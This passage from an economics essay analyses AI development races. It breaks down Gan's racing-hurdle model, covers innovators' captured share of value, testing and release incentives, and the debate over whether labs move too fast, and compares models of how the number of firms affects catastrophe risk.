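Suppose deployment costs 10 and has a 90 percent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each of the two players 100 (these numbers are invented). The planner counts both players' losses and waits until success is worth about 33. Someone who counted only one player's loss would deploy at about 22.

Impatience explains little of the gap between the equilibrium speed and the joint optimum. In the version of the race solved by hand, the equilibrium speed with three firms is 0.25 at any discount rate, because each firm's expected payoff at that speed is zero and it loses nothing from a delay. Cutting the discount rate from 5 to 1 percent lowers the joint optimum from 5.0 to 2.6 percent, so with three firms, greater patience widens the gap.

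The causes are hard to separate in this model because whether the hazard externality speeds up a race on its own depends on who benefits when one firm arrives early. Suppose the firms split the prize equally, whoever won. Each firm's payoff would then be one Nth of the combined payoff, so each would choose the joint optimum without any rule. Each would ignore both the danger it created for the others and the benefit of bringing their shares of the prize forward, and these two omissions would cancel exactly.

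### Gan's general rule

In Gan's model, a lab's early arrival brings forward only its own payoff, so the hazard externality has an effect even without a contest. The share of computing power that each of N labs puts into capability research determines the date T at which that lab completes the takeoff period. Each lab has an existing business that it keeps if there is no catastrophe, and one of them also wins the prize. A lab's expected payoff is

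(chance that the industry survives) × e^(−rT) × (chance of winning × prize + existing business).

A lab's chance of winning depends only on how far ahead of or behind its rivals it arrives, so if every lab arrived a month earlier, no lab's chance would change. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by e^k, where k measures how much a head start matters. At k = 0 every lab is equally likely to win, and at very high k the first to arrive almost certainly wins. Gan's baseline value is 0.075, at which a 12-month lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. Against two rivals who arrive at the same time as each other, that lead raises a lab's chance of winning from a third to 55 percent.

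Now suppose that the labs are level and one of them considers arriving a month earlier. Measured as fractions of its expected payoff, three things change:

1. It gets its payoff a month sooner, which is worth r.
2. Its chance of winning rises from 1/N by k(N − 1)/N². If the prize makes up a share p of the industry's total value (the prize plus all the existing businesses), this is worth k(N − 1)p/N.
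3. The industry's cumulative hazard rises. If all the labs sped up together by a month, it would rise by V, the value of a month. One lab's development carries one Nth of the hazard, so its month adds V/N.

In equilibrium the gain from arriving earlier equals the loss:

V/N = r + k(N − 1)p/N.

Multiplying by N gives the main part of Gan's Proposition 1:

V = Nr + k(N − 1)p.

A racing lab accepts a month's delay only if that month is worth more than the right-hand side, which Gan calls the lab's hurdle. Under a common rule, the hurdle is just r. The rule changes every lab's speed at once, so no lab gains on another, and the full V counts against speed.

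Dollar amounts make the accounting easier to follow. Take three labs with existing businesses worth 50 billion dollars each and a prize of 150 billion. Each lab's stake is then worth 100 billion on average, and p is one half, as in Gan's baseline. The discount rate is 0.25 percent a month. If one lab arrives a month earlier at the racing speed, the effects in billions of dollars are:

| | The faster lab | Its two rivals together |
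| --- | --- | --- |
| Getting its payoff sooner | +0.25 | 0 |
| Chance of winning the prize | +2.50 | −2.50 |
| Risk of catastrophe | −2.75 | −5.50 |
| Total | 0 | −8.00 |

The lab has no reason to speed up or slow down, even though its rivals would be 8 billion dollars better off if it waited a month.

### Splitting the gap into its parts

The racing hurdle is the sum of three terms. With Gan's baseline numbers, in percent a month, they are:

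| Part | Formula | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Business stealing | k(N − 1)p | 7.50 |
| Racing hurdle | Nr + k(N − 1)p | 8.25 |

Discounting does not contribute to the gap between the two hurdles, because it is in the common rule's hurdle too. The hazard externality raises r to Nr, because a lab that bears a third of the added hazard needs three times as large a reduction before it will accept a delay. Business stealing accounts for the remaining 7.5 points, or about 94 percent of the gap. With one lab, the externality and business-stealing terms are both zero and the hurdle is r, so Gan's rule gives no gap, as in the hand-solved race.

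The contest accounts for 94 percent of the difference in hurdles because labs would not be going that fast without it. The dollar example measures the harm that another month of speed does to rivals once labs are already going that fast, and most of that harm is added risk. The two results are therefore consistent.

The 94 percent attributed to business stealing also includes an effect it produces jointly with the hazard externality. A lab compares its private gain from speed with its private share of the hazard. With three labs and the baseline numbers, business stealing raises a lab's gain from a month's head start 11-fold, from 0.25 to 2.75 percent. The hazard externality cuts the hazard the lab counts to a third, because the lab ignores the harm to the other two. Together, the two forces raise the hurdle 33-fold, from 0.25 to 8.25 percent.

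Gan calculates the outcome when each force acts alone. Each cell below shows the hurdle in percent per month, then the resulting probability of catastrophe.

| | Prize unaffected by speed | Prize favours early arrival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab counts all the hazard it adds | 0.25; 6% | 2.75; 33% |
| Lab counts one third of the hazard it adds | 0.75; 12% | 8.25; 75% |

Relative to the common rule, the hazard externality alone raises the hurdle by 0.5 percentage points, and business stealing alone raises it by 2.5. The racing hurdle, which reflects both, is 8.25 percent, 5 points higher than the 3.25 percent we would get by adding the separate effects. The extra 5 points arise because a lab that competes for the prize also counts only a third of the danger.

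The share of the extra risk that business stealing causes therefore has no single correct value, because it depends on which cause is removed first. If the contest is removed first, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap with the common rule. If the labs first start to count all the hazard they add, the probability falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Gan reports both shares and their average, 65 percent.

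These percentages depend on the scenario. Gan chose k so that the racing labs would put half their computing power into capability research, rather than measuring how much a head start helps an AI lab. Business stealing therefore accounts for whatever part of that speed discounting and the hazard externality do not explain. If full-speed development carried a 25 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 75, business stealing's average share would fall to 44 percent. The formula and the conclusion that each force strengthens the other do not depend on these numbers.

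### When a higher hurdle means a faster race

The equation gives the hurdle, but a higher hurdle implies a faster lab only if we also assume that the value of a month rises with speed. Under that assumption, the common rule produces the slowest speed, labs that face no contest but ignore the harm to others go faster, and racing labs go fastest.

The value of a month usually rises with speed in Gan's baseline because faster labs reach dangerous capabilities with less safety knowledge, so an extra month of research removes more hazard. But if the full-speed takeoff lasts nine months instead of 18 and still carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, each month of exposure is much more dangerous. At 50 percent research, a month's delay still gains 11.0 percent through extra knowledge, but it loses 6.4 percent through longer exposure, compared with 2.6 percent in the baseline. In this case,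 the value of a month peaks at 16 percent research and falls at higher speeds.

On the falling stretch, the speed that solves the equation can be the *worst* one for a lab. A lab whose rivals are at 50 percent would do better by slowing almost to a stop or by going as fast as it can. If k keeps its baseline value of 0.075, all three labs end up at the maximum, which is 95 percent of computing power because safety research uses the other 5 percent. Labs also reach the maximum whenever the hurdle is above the value of a month at every speed. The equality in Proposition 1 then no longer holds, because the labs would go faster if they had more computing power.

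## When private developers may be too slow instead

In the models so far, firms move too fast because each ignores the losses its speed imposes on its rivals. Each firm also ignores how much customers and other firms gain from getting a new technology sooner. If those gains are large enough, even racing firms may move more slowly than a planner would like.

### How much of the value innovators keep

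In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value their innovations created in the United States between 1948 and 2001. He inferred this from how profits and prices moved as productivity rose. By his estimate, innovators start with about 7 percent of the gain, and imitation erodes that share by roughly 20 percent a year. Nearly all the rest goes to customers through lower prices.

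Other firms also benefit by learning from research they did not pay for. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated this benefit from business stealing. They could do so because firms that patent in the same technical fields can learn from each other, while firms that sell in the same industries compete for customers, and many pairs of firms are close in one respect and far apart in the other. To isolate the effect of research spending, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter a firm's spending for reasons unrelated to its prospects. They found that research returned at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it.

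An update with data to 2015, by Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, put the ratio at about four. Their formulas split the yearly return on an extra dollar of research as follows, in cents:

| | Return to the firm | Return to society |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm's own productivity | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Sales taken from rivals | 10.1 | 0 |
| Gains to firms in similar fields | 0 | 54.2 |
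| Total | 13.6 | 57.7 |

About three quarters of a firm's return on research is business stealing, but that return is still less than a quarter of society's. The split is rough because it treats all firms as identical and assumes that half of the value a firm loses to a rival's research is lost output and the other half is lower prices.

Firms in an ordinary patent race can be too slow if they capture only a small share of an invention's value. In the earlier example, two firms competing for a $100 million prize each chose a discovery rate of 0.35 a year, when 0.20 would have maximised their combined payoff. That assumed the prize was the invention's full value. If the invention is worth $450 million to society and the prize is still $100 million, a planner would also choose 0.35, so the firms' rate is optimal because the effects of racing and uncaptured value offset each other. Firms that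 keep less than about 22 percent of the value are too slow. If they keep 2.2 percent, Nordhaus's figure, the planner would choose a rate of about 0.8.

None of this evidence includes a catastrophe, and a shared catastrophe changes the argument. A firm that keeps 2 percent of a technology's benefits counts 2 percent of the gain from getting them sooner, but also 2 percent of the loss if a disaster destroys them. Its share therefore doesn't affect whether the gain outweighs the risk, so neither of the hurdles in Gan's model depends on how much of the total value the labs keep. Uncaptured benefits slow a firm down when moving faster has other costs, such as research spending or compensation to accident victims.

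Spillovers are also less beneficial in a dangerous race. If one lab's discoveries help its rivals move faster, that speed adds to the risk, and the first lab has no reason to take this into account either.

### When one firm's incentives match society's

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares the benefits a developer ignores with the harms it ignores. The paper starts with a single firm that has a finished AI system and two periods in which to sell it. If the system is safe, the firm earns a profit in each period it sells the system, and customers receive a *consumer surplus*, which is what the system is worth to them beyond the price they pay. If the system is unsafe, it causes a disaster in the period it is released. The firm pays part of the damage as liability, and others bear the rest.

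The firm can release the system at once or spend the first period testing it. Release reveals whether the system is safe, and if there is a disaster, the firm withdraws the system and the harm stops. Tests never produce false alarms, but they miss some unsafe systems.

The firm's decisions match the planner's exactly when

uncompensated harm / liability = consumer surplus / profit.

The firm must bear the same share of the harm as it keeps of the benefit. If its share of the harm is smaller, it releases too readily, and if it is larger, the firm is too cautious.

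Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe system earns the firm 1 billion dollars a period and gives customers a surplus of 4 billion. The firm's liability for a disaster is 2 billion, tests catch three quarters of unsafe systems, and both periods count equally. The firm keeps a fifth of the benefit, so its incentives are right if total harm is 10 billion. Whatever the total harm, the firm skips testing as long as the system has less than a 40 percent chance of being unsafe. The planner's limit depends on the harm:

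| Total harm | Uncompensated harm / liability | Consumer surplus / profit | Planner skips testing below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | 1 | 4 | 62.5% |
| 10 billion | 4 | 4 | 40% |
| 40 billion | 19 | 4 | 14.3% |

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the system is unsafe, in which case releasing it would cause 40 billion in total harm. A firm that releases at once has a 0.8 probability of earning two periods of profit and a 0.2 probability of losing 2 billion, for an expected gain of 1.2 billion. Testing first would bring it only 0.7 billion because it would give up a period of sales. For society, immediate release is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0, while testing first is worth 2 billion, so a planner would test the system but the firm releases it at once.

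If total harm is only 4 billion and the chance of an unsafe system is 50 percent, the firm tests first, whereas a planner would release immediately. The firm bears half of the harm but keeps only a fifth of the benefit, so it can be too slow without making a mistake.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

Choi and colleagues find that competition between two firms can cause either early release or delay, even if liability is set so that the firms' combined interests match society's. In their model, each firm has its own system, and the two systems' risks are correlated because AI developers use similar methods and may inherit the same flaws. If both firms sell in the same period, they split the market. A firm that releases a safe system in the first period has a *first-mover advantage*, meaning it keeps more than half of the market if its rival enters later. Each firm sees its own test results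 and whether any system its rival released turned out to be safe.

When tests are perfect, nobody learns anything from an early release that a test would not have shown. If early release also loses money on average, the firms would do best together by waiting, but each is still tempted to release early. Suppose the whole market yields 100 million dollars of profit a period, liability for a disaster is also 100 million, and a first mover keeps 80 percent of the market. If the correlation is 0.5 and each system has a 52 percent chance of being unsafe, a firm that releases early and alone expects to lose 4 million in the first period. But its early lead is worth 10.7 million in later periods, so each firm releases early whatever the other does. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

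At a 55 percent chance of an unsafe system, the expected loss from releasing alone is 10 million and the lead is worth 9.8 million, so neither firm would release first. But if its rival is releasing, a firm shares both the market and the loss, and releasing costs it only 5 million. Both firms may therefore release because each expects the other to. At a 60 percent chance of an unsafe system, both wait.

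Now suppose that tests catch only three quarters of unsafe systems and that the two systems are perfectly correlated, so they are either both safe or both unsafe. A rival's release is then a perfect test that costs the other firm nothing. With a 60 percent chance that the systems are unsafe, and a first mover that keeps 60 percent of the market, the firms' expected profits in millions of dollars are:

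| | Rival releases early | Rival waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm releases early | Firm 10, rival 10 | Firm 4, rival 16 |
| Firm waits | Firm 16, rival 4 | Firm 6.9, rival 6.9 |

A firm that waits while its rival releases gets 40 percent of the market if the system is safe and pays nothing if it isn't, so its expected profit is 16 million. The firm that releases first bears the whole risk and expects 4 million, less than the 6.9 million it would expect if both firms waited. So neither releases, and together they expect 13.8 million instead of the 20 million they would expect if one did. This is *free-riding*, because each firm wants the information from an early release but would prefer the other to take the risk.

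Firms can usually free-ride only when their risks are correlated, because otherwise a firm learns nothing about its own system from a rival's experience. Choi and colleagues found another reason to wait, which applies even when risks are uncorrelated. If going first brings little advantage and the rival's system is likely to fail, a firm that waits may soon have the whole market to itself.

### What happens as the risk rises

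Choi and colleagues trace both distortions in a version where liability equals one period's profit, the two periods count equally, and the firms avoid an equilibrium that is worse for both of them. As the chance of an unsafe system rises, the model passes through three ranges. With a first mover that keeps 60 percent of the market, their formulas put the boundaries here:

| Chance that a system is unsafe | Possible distortion |
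| --- | --- |
| 50% to 54.5% | Both firms release too early |
| 54.5% to 73.2% | Too few firms release early |
| Above 73.2% | None, because everyone waits |

At lower risks, an early lead is probably worth having. As the risk grows, going first becomes less attractive and a rival's experience becomes more useful, so firms hold back even when an early release would raise their combined profit. When the risk exceeds 73.2 percent, waiting is best for the firms both jointly and individually. A larger first-mover advantage extends the range of risks at which an early lead is worth having. If the first mover keeps 80 percent of the market, that range extends to 61.5 percent.

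The percentages are high because liability is low. If a disaster cost the firm nine times a period's profit, early release would lose money on average whenever the chance of disaster was 10 percent or higher. Whether a distortion occurs within its range of probabilities also depends on how good the tests are and how closely the systems' risks are correlated. Higher correlation makes a race to the bottom more likely because it makes it more likely that both systems are safe, which is when an early lead is profitable.

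The benchmark in the second range is the firms' joint profit, so "too few" means too few for the firms. Choi and colleagues show that when the harm to society is very large and the two periods have similar weight, welfare is highest if neither firm releases early. Free-riding then delays a release that society would want to delay anyway. (The result can reverse if the later period counts for much more, since an early disaster may prevent a later one.)

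The free-riding argument also depends on the rival surviving the disaster. In this model, the unsafe system comes off the market, the damage stops, and the other firm learns from it. A catastrophe that ends every firm leaves no one to learn from it, so waiting for another firm to release first offers no protection. The firms in the model are also choosing when to release a finished system. A lab that delays a release can keep developing the next system, so too few releases do not necessarily mean that the technology is advancing too slowly.

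### The costs of delay

The benefits that firms ignore may include many lives. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues for acceleration mainly because it would benefit billions of people alive today, through faster medical progress, greater prosperity and a wider choice of products. Bostrom's case for speed also relies on the deaths that early success would prevent. A company that releases a cure a month earlier earns an extra month of sales, which may be far less than the month is worth to the patients who would otherwise have died.

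Slowing down may also increase other risks. In a discussion of Sharpe's (2025) essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that if the United States slowed down alone, China would close the gap, and the tighter race would leave both countries less room for safety work when it mattered most. Another commenter, Larks, gave three ways this prediction could be wrong: China might gain a lead large enough to relax, it might stop too because it had less reason to hurry, or it might slow down because it had been copying the United States. Shulman thought the first two less likely and saw some truth in the third, but still expected the gap to close.

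Shulman's argument is about a country that slows down alone, and Shulman supports international agreements under which governments would restrain their companies together. The argument therefore gives no reason for a planner who sets everyone's speed to choose a faster one, but it does imply that the speed the planner would choose can be a poor guide for one country acting alone.

### Barnett's objection to the race argument

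Sharpe had argued that developers face a coordination problem in which nobody wants to urge caution while others surge ahead. Matthew Barnett disputed this in the same discussion on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum in May 2025. Barnett argued that extinction would kill a lab's engineers and investors along with everyone else, and that the main benefits of AI would also be widely shared, so a lab weighing its own interests already accounts for much of society's. Labs that seem to be racing may simply disagree with their critics about the size of the risks and benefits.

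In the race solved by hand, this would be right if the firms shared the whole prize equally, but one firm wins commercial leadership at another's expense. In a later comment that continues the same argument, the writer, almost certainly Barnett again, concedes this. The writer accepts that a slight lead can decide whether a firm goes bankrupt or makes enormous profits, and that AI would probably advance more slowly without competition, but denies that the best pace for society is much slower than the pace we observe.

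This second version is harder to dismiss because export controls, tariffs and regulation already slow AI down. The comment points out that politicians can win credit for such measures while the whole world shares the losses. The race models compare competing firms with a planner in a world without these measures, so they could be right about the effect of competition even if the observed pace is close to optimal or slower.

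The commenter also proposes a test: if labs wanted everyone to slow down, they would lobby for international limits while continuing to race, and the commenter knew of no such lobbying. But a lack of lobbying would be weak evidence that labs don't want a slowdown, since a lab might want limits and still not lobby for them because it doubts they would bind its rivals. A lab that expects to win may also prefer the race to a rule that freezes its lead. Even if every lab preferred today's pace, that would show only that the pace suits the labs, while the dispute is about whether it is good for everyone else.

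### How large the ignored harm must be

If innovators keep 2.2 percent of the benefits, total benefits are about 45 times the innovator's profit. Under the alignment condition, a firm then releases too early only if the total harm is more than 45 times its own loss. For a lab with 100 billion dollars to lose, the disaster would have to cost more than 4.5 trillion dollars, or roughly two weeks of world output. For a lab with a trillion dollars to lose, the threshold is 45 trillion dollars, or about five months of world output.

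Human extinction is far above both figures, but most software failures are far below them. A company that had to compensate everyone harmed by a diagnostic tool, for example, could easily be too cautious about releasing it, even if the same company is too quick to release another product.

In Gan's model, a month of delay at full speed would reduce cumulative hazard by 0.31 percentage points if full-speed development carried a 5 percent probability of catastrophe, and by 1.7 points if it carried a 25 percent probability. But if success would nearly end death from ageing and disease, as Bostrom assumes, delay also has a downside, because about 0.2 percent of people die in each month of waiting.

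If life after AI is so good that present life hardly counts beside it, the planner loses about 0.46 percent a month by waiting, including discounting at 3 percent a year. This loss exceeds the benefit of the delay if the probability of catastrophe is 5 percent, but is much smaller than the benefit if the probability is 25 percent. Interpolating between Gan's two figures puts the break-even probability at about 7 percent. If life after AI is longer but no better, people lose less by waiting because they enjoy the months in between. The loss then falls to about 0.2 percent a month, and the break-even probability to about 3 percent.

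On these assumptions, Barnett's conclusion holds if full-speed development has less than a few percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and fails if the chance is much higher. The assumptions favour speed, because under them AI almost eliminates death as soon as it arrives, and people not yet born are left out. They also include Gan's guess about how productive safety research is. If that research achieved little, delay would be worth less at any level of danger.

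### A check for a particular race

To test whether the benefits that firms don't capture are large enough to justify the speed of a race, an assessor can imagine every firm arriving one month earlier than it is now on course to.

1. Estimate what people outside the firms would gain from having the technology for that extra month, including any lives saved.
2. Estimate what the same people would lose in a catastrophe, including what they already have.
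3. Divide the first figure by the second. The result is the break-even risk: the largest increase in the probability of catastrophe that would leave outsiders no worse off.
4. Estimate how much the lost month would actually add to that probability, and compare.

If the added risk is above break-even, outsiders would be better off with a slower race. If the firms are also at or above the speed that maximises their joint profit, neither group gains from the extra speed, and the race is too fast. When the added risk is below break-even, the firms are too slow only if outsiders would gain more from earlier arrival than the firms would lose.

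Suppose that AI would give outsiders 10 trillion dollars a year and save no lives, and that a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, with each life valued at a cautious 1 million dollars. A month's benefits are then worth about 0.83 trillion dollars and the catastrophe would cost 8,000 trillion, so getting the benefits a month sooner breaks even if it adds about 0.01 percentage points of risk. Even in Gan's scenario with a 5 percent danger, a lost month at full speed adds about 0.3 points, about 30 times as much. Economic benefits alone therefore can't justify the pace in that scenario, and the case for speed has to rest on lives saved.

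Suppose a delivery robot would bring outsiders 1 billion dollars a month, and its worst plausible failure would cost them 20 billion. Releasing it a month earlier would benefit them on balance if that raised the chance of such a failure by less than 5 percentage points. Cutting a month of testing would rarely raise it that much.

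## How the number of firms changes speed and risk

Economists who model dangerous races agree that two competing firms take more risk than one firm alone, but they disagree about the effect of adding more firms. In most of their models, each additional firm makes the race more dangerous, but in one model the danger is greatest with two firms.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. In Loury's patent race, adding firms slows each firm but speeds up the industry. Similarly, each firm in a dangerous race can become more careful while the total risk grows. The rest of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who can cause the catastrophe and how much a firm gains by being slightly less careful than its rivals.

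### Cutting safety to win

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causes a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one. The losing teams can't cause a disaster.

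A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call e the *enmity* between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. For competing firms, e is the prize, meaning how much more the winner gets than a surviving loser.

The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with caution. If µ is 1, a team gains as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If µ is 10, dropping all its precautions gains it only a tenth as much as that increase in capability would.

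Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than losing to a rival, so the team gains εse/µ.
- It is more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n.

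The gain equals the cost at

s = µ/(en),

and if this is above 1, the teams take every precaution. With e and µ both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. The gain from cutting safety is the same for any number of teams, but the cost shrinks as teams join, because a team with many rivals will probably lose, and a loser's carelessness does no harm.

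Less hostility makes the race safer. If hostility (e) falls to 0.5, both teams in a two-team race take every precaution, and the probability of disaster in a five-team race falls to 60 percent.

The effect of extra teams can reverse when teams know something about capability. These are the probabilities of disaster with e = 1:

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
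| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety to compensate, and strong teams don't need to. At µ = 10, a team with one rival cuts safety if its capability is below 2, and both teams are that weak in 4 percent of races. A team with four rivals cuts safety if its capability is below 5, but all five teams are below 5 in only about 3 percent of races. Even then, the best of the five is usually close to 5 and takes little risk. More teams therefore make a disaster less likely in this case, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.

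When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses how careful to be based on how far ahead it is. A team with a big lead can be careful and still win, but with five teams the top two are usually close together, so the leader has less room to be careful.

Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, which they describe as an information hazard. Whether disaster is more likely when each team knows only its own capability or when each knows every team's depends on the model's parameters. With e = 0.5, µ = 1 and two teams, the probability of disaster is 56 percent in the first case and 42 percent in the second.

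The warning about information applies mainly to races in which a small lead settles the outcome. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied states competing for a dangerous military technology and found that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of victory. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, summarise an earlier version of that work as finding that making capabilities public reduces the risk unless the rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

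### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each new team brings its own capability. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead keep the industry's total resources fixed and divide them among more firms, as might happen if several AI companies had to share a limited supply of chips. Each firm splits its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI.

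As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. The industry gets faster even though it has no more resources than before, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes," Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy.

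A small change to the race solved by hand earlier gives the same pattern. In that race, a firm that put a share x of its own resources into speed finished at a rate of x a year. Suppose instead that each of N firms has one Nth of a fixed pool, so that it finishes at a rate of x/N. If it wins, it still causes a catastrophe with probability x. With the same 5 percent discount rate, the equilibrium is:

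| Number of firms | Share of resources spent on speed | Catastrophe probability | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11.6% | 11.6% | 8.6 years |
| 2 | 21.4% | 21.4% | 4.7 years |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 4.0 years |
| 4 | 26.8% | 26.8% | 3.7 years |

Four firms finish more than twice as soon as one firm would with the same total resources, because they spend less on safety.

When each firm had its own resources, the catastrophe probability was 20.8 percent with two firms and 27.1 percent with four. So richer firms are slightly safer when there are two and slightly more dangerous when there are four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar pattern in their model, where more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at a critical number of firms. Above that number, achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

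### When the most reckless firm sets the risk

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the effect of the number of firms. Polborn wrote it a year before co-writing the AGI paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, and the two papers make different assumptions about how a race works.

In Polborn's model, each firm chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but past some unknown level they cause a catastrophe. If any firm crosses that level, everyone suffers, so the firm with the loosest restrictions determines the risk. Polborn's historical example is the fear among Manhattan Project physicists that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. If every bomb above a certain size would have ignited it, the danger would have depended on the size of the largest bomb,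 not the number of countries building bombs.

A firm that is more careful than the least careful one lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. So in equilibrium all the firms are equally careful, even if some value winning much more than others do. The firm that values winning most determines that level of care, because it is the most tempted to lower it.

To see why two firms are the worst case, suppose that N firms are equally loose and one of them loosens its restrictions by another 1 percent. In this contest, a firm's chance of winning is its looseness raised to the power α, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the firms. The higher α is, the more a small advantage matters. The firm's chance of winning rises, in percentage points, by about

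α × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N) = α(N − 1)/N².

Here 1/N is the firm's current chance of winning, and 1 − 1/N is the chance it could still take from its rivals. A firm with no rivals has nothing to take, so the gain is zero. The product, (N − 1)/N², peaks at 0.25 with two firms and falls to 0.09 with ten.

The firm compares this gain with the added risk. Let the loss that a firm suffers in a catastrophe be 1, and let π be the value of the prize in the same units. The firm also loses its expected prize, π/N, so its total loss is 1 + π/N. If π is 0.1, this is 1.05 with two firms and 1.01 with ten. Going from two firms to ten therefore reduces the gain from loosening by almost two thirds but hardly changes the loss from a catastrophe. As Polborn explains, being wiped out is equally bad for a firm however many others are wiped out with it.

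If the probability of catastrophe P rises in proportion to looseness, the gain and the cost are equal when

(1 − P) × π × α(N − 1)/N² = P × (1 + π/N).

With a prize of 0.1 and α at 30, two firms have P/(1 − P) = 0.714, which means a 42 percent probability of catastrophe. Polborn's formula gives 21 percent for ten firms, but it only makes sure that no firm wants to loosen its restrictions a little. If all ten were at 21 percent, a firm that loosened by a tenth would raise its own chance of winning from 10 to 66 percent, and the risk of catastrophe only from 21 to 23 percent. It would do so. Polborn's full condition for an equilibrium also rules out large jumps like this one, and the risk then falls much more gently:

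| Number of firms | (N − 1)/N² | Catastrophe probability, small steps only | Catastrophe probability, large jumps included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.250 | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.222 | 39% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.160 | 32% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.090 | 21% | 34% |

These are the safest equilibria. There is always another in which every firm drops all its restrictions, because a firm gains nothing by keeping its own when the others have dropped theirs. Polborn assumes firms settle on the safest one, which is probably harder for ten firms than for two.

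The comparison also assumes that new firms are no more eager to win than the existing ones. If two firms value the prize at 0.1 and a third joins that values it at 0.2, the probability of catastrophe rises from 42 to about 56 percent. An industry with more firms is more likely to include a very eager one, which in this model is enough to make all the others reckless.

### Who can cause the disaster

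Extra rivals make the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* more reckless and Polborn's firms more careful, mainly because carelessness adds different amounts to the risk they face. A team's safety cuts can cause a disaster only if it wins, which becomes less likely with every new rival, whereas one of Polborn's firms can cause the catastrophe whether it wins or not.

Each firm may instead have its own, independent chance of causing a disaster. Jensen and colleagues use this as their main case, but also consider one where only the winner can cause a disaster. With three developers who each run a 10 percent risk, the total risk is 10 percent if only the winner can cause a disaster and 27 percent if all three can.

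The next table shows the effect of this assumption with everything else held the same. It uses Polborn's contest with a prize of 0.1, but with α lowered to 1, so a firm's chance of winning is proportional to its looseness. The figures are the total probability of catastrophe in equilibrium.

| Number of firms | The loosest firm sets the risk | Only the winner can cause a catastrophe | Every firm can, independently |
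| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 6.8% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 7.6% | 8.5% |

Adding firms lowers the overall risk only if that risk depends solely on the least careful firm. When firms' risks are independent, each firm is just as careful as in that case, and its own chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 2.3 percent with two firms to 0.9 percent with ten. But the chance that at least one of the ten causes a catastrophe is 8.5 percent. Someone who looked only at each firm's behavior would wrongly conclude that competition had made the industry safer.

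For AI, the assumption that only the winner could cause a disaster is hard to believe, since a lab that comes second will also have a powerful system. The other two assumptions are extremes, and AI probably falls between them. Choi and colleagues assumed that AI developers' risks are correlated because their methods are similar. If the same flaw appears in every lab's systems once they reach a certain capability, a tenth lab adds little danger unless it goes further than the rest. But if disasters come from a lab's own mistakes, such as a badly run test or a stolen model, each lab adds a separate risk.

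### Adding labs in Gan's model

Gan's Proposition 2 concerns the racing hurdle when new labs bring their own computing power. The racing hurdle is the cut in hazard that a lab demands before it accepts a month's delay. A lab with a higher hurdle normally moves faster.

Gan first assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same for any number of labs, so that each of N labs accounts for one Nth of it. The hurdle then always rises as labs join. A head start improves a lab's payoff by less when it has more rivals, but the part of the hazard that the lab counts shrinks faster still. With a prize worth three times a lab's existing business, the results are:

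| Number of labs | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
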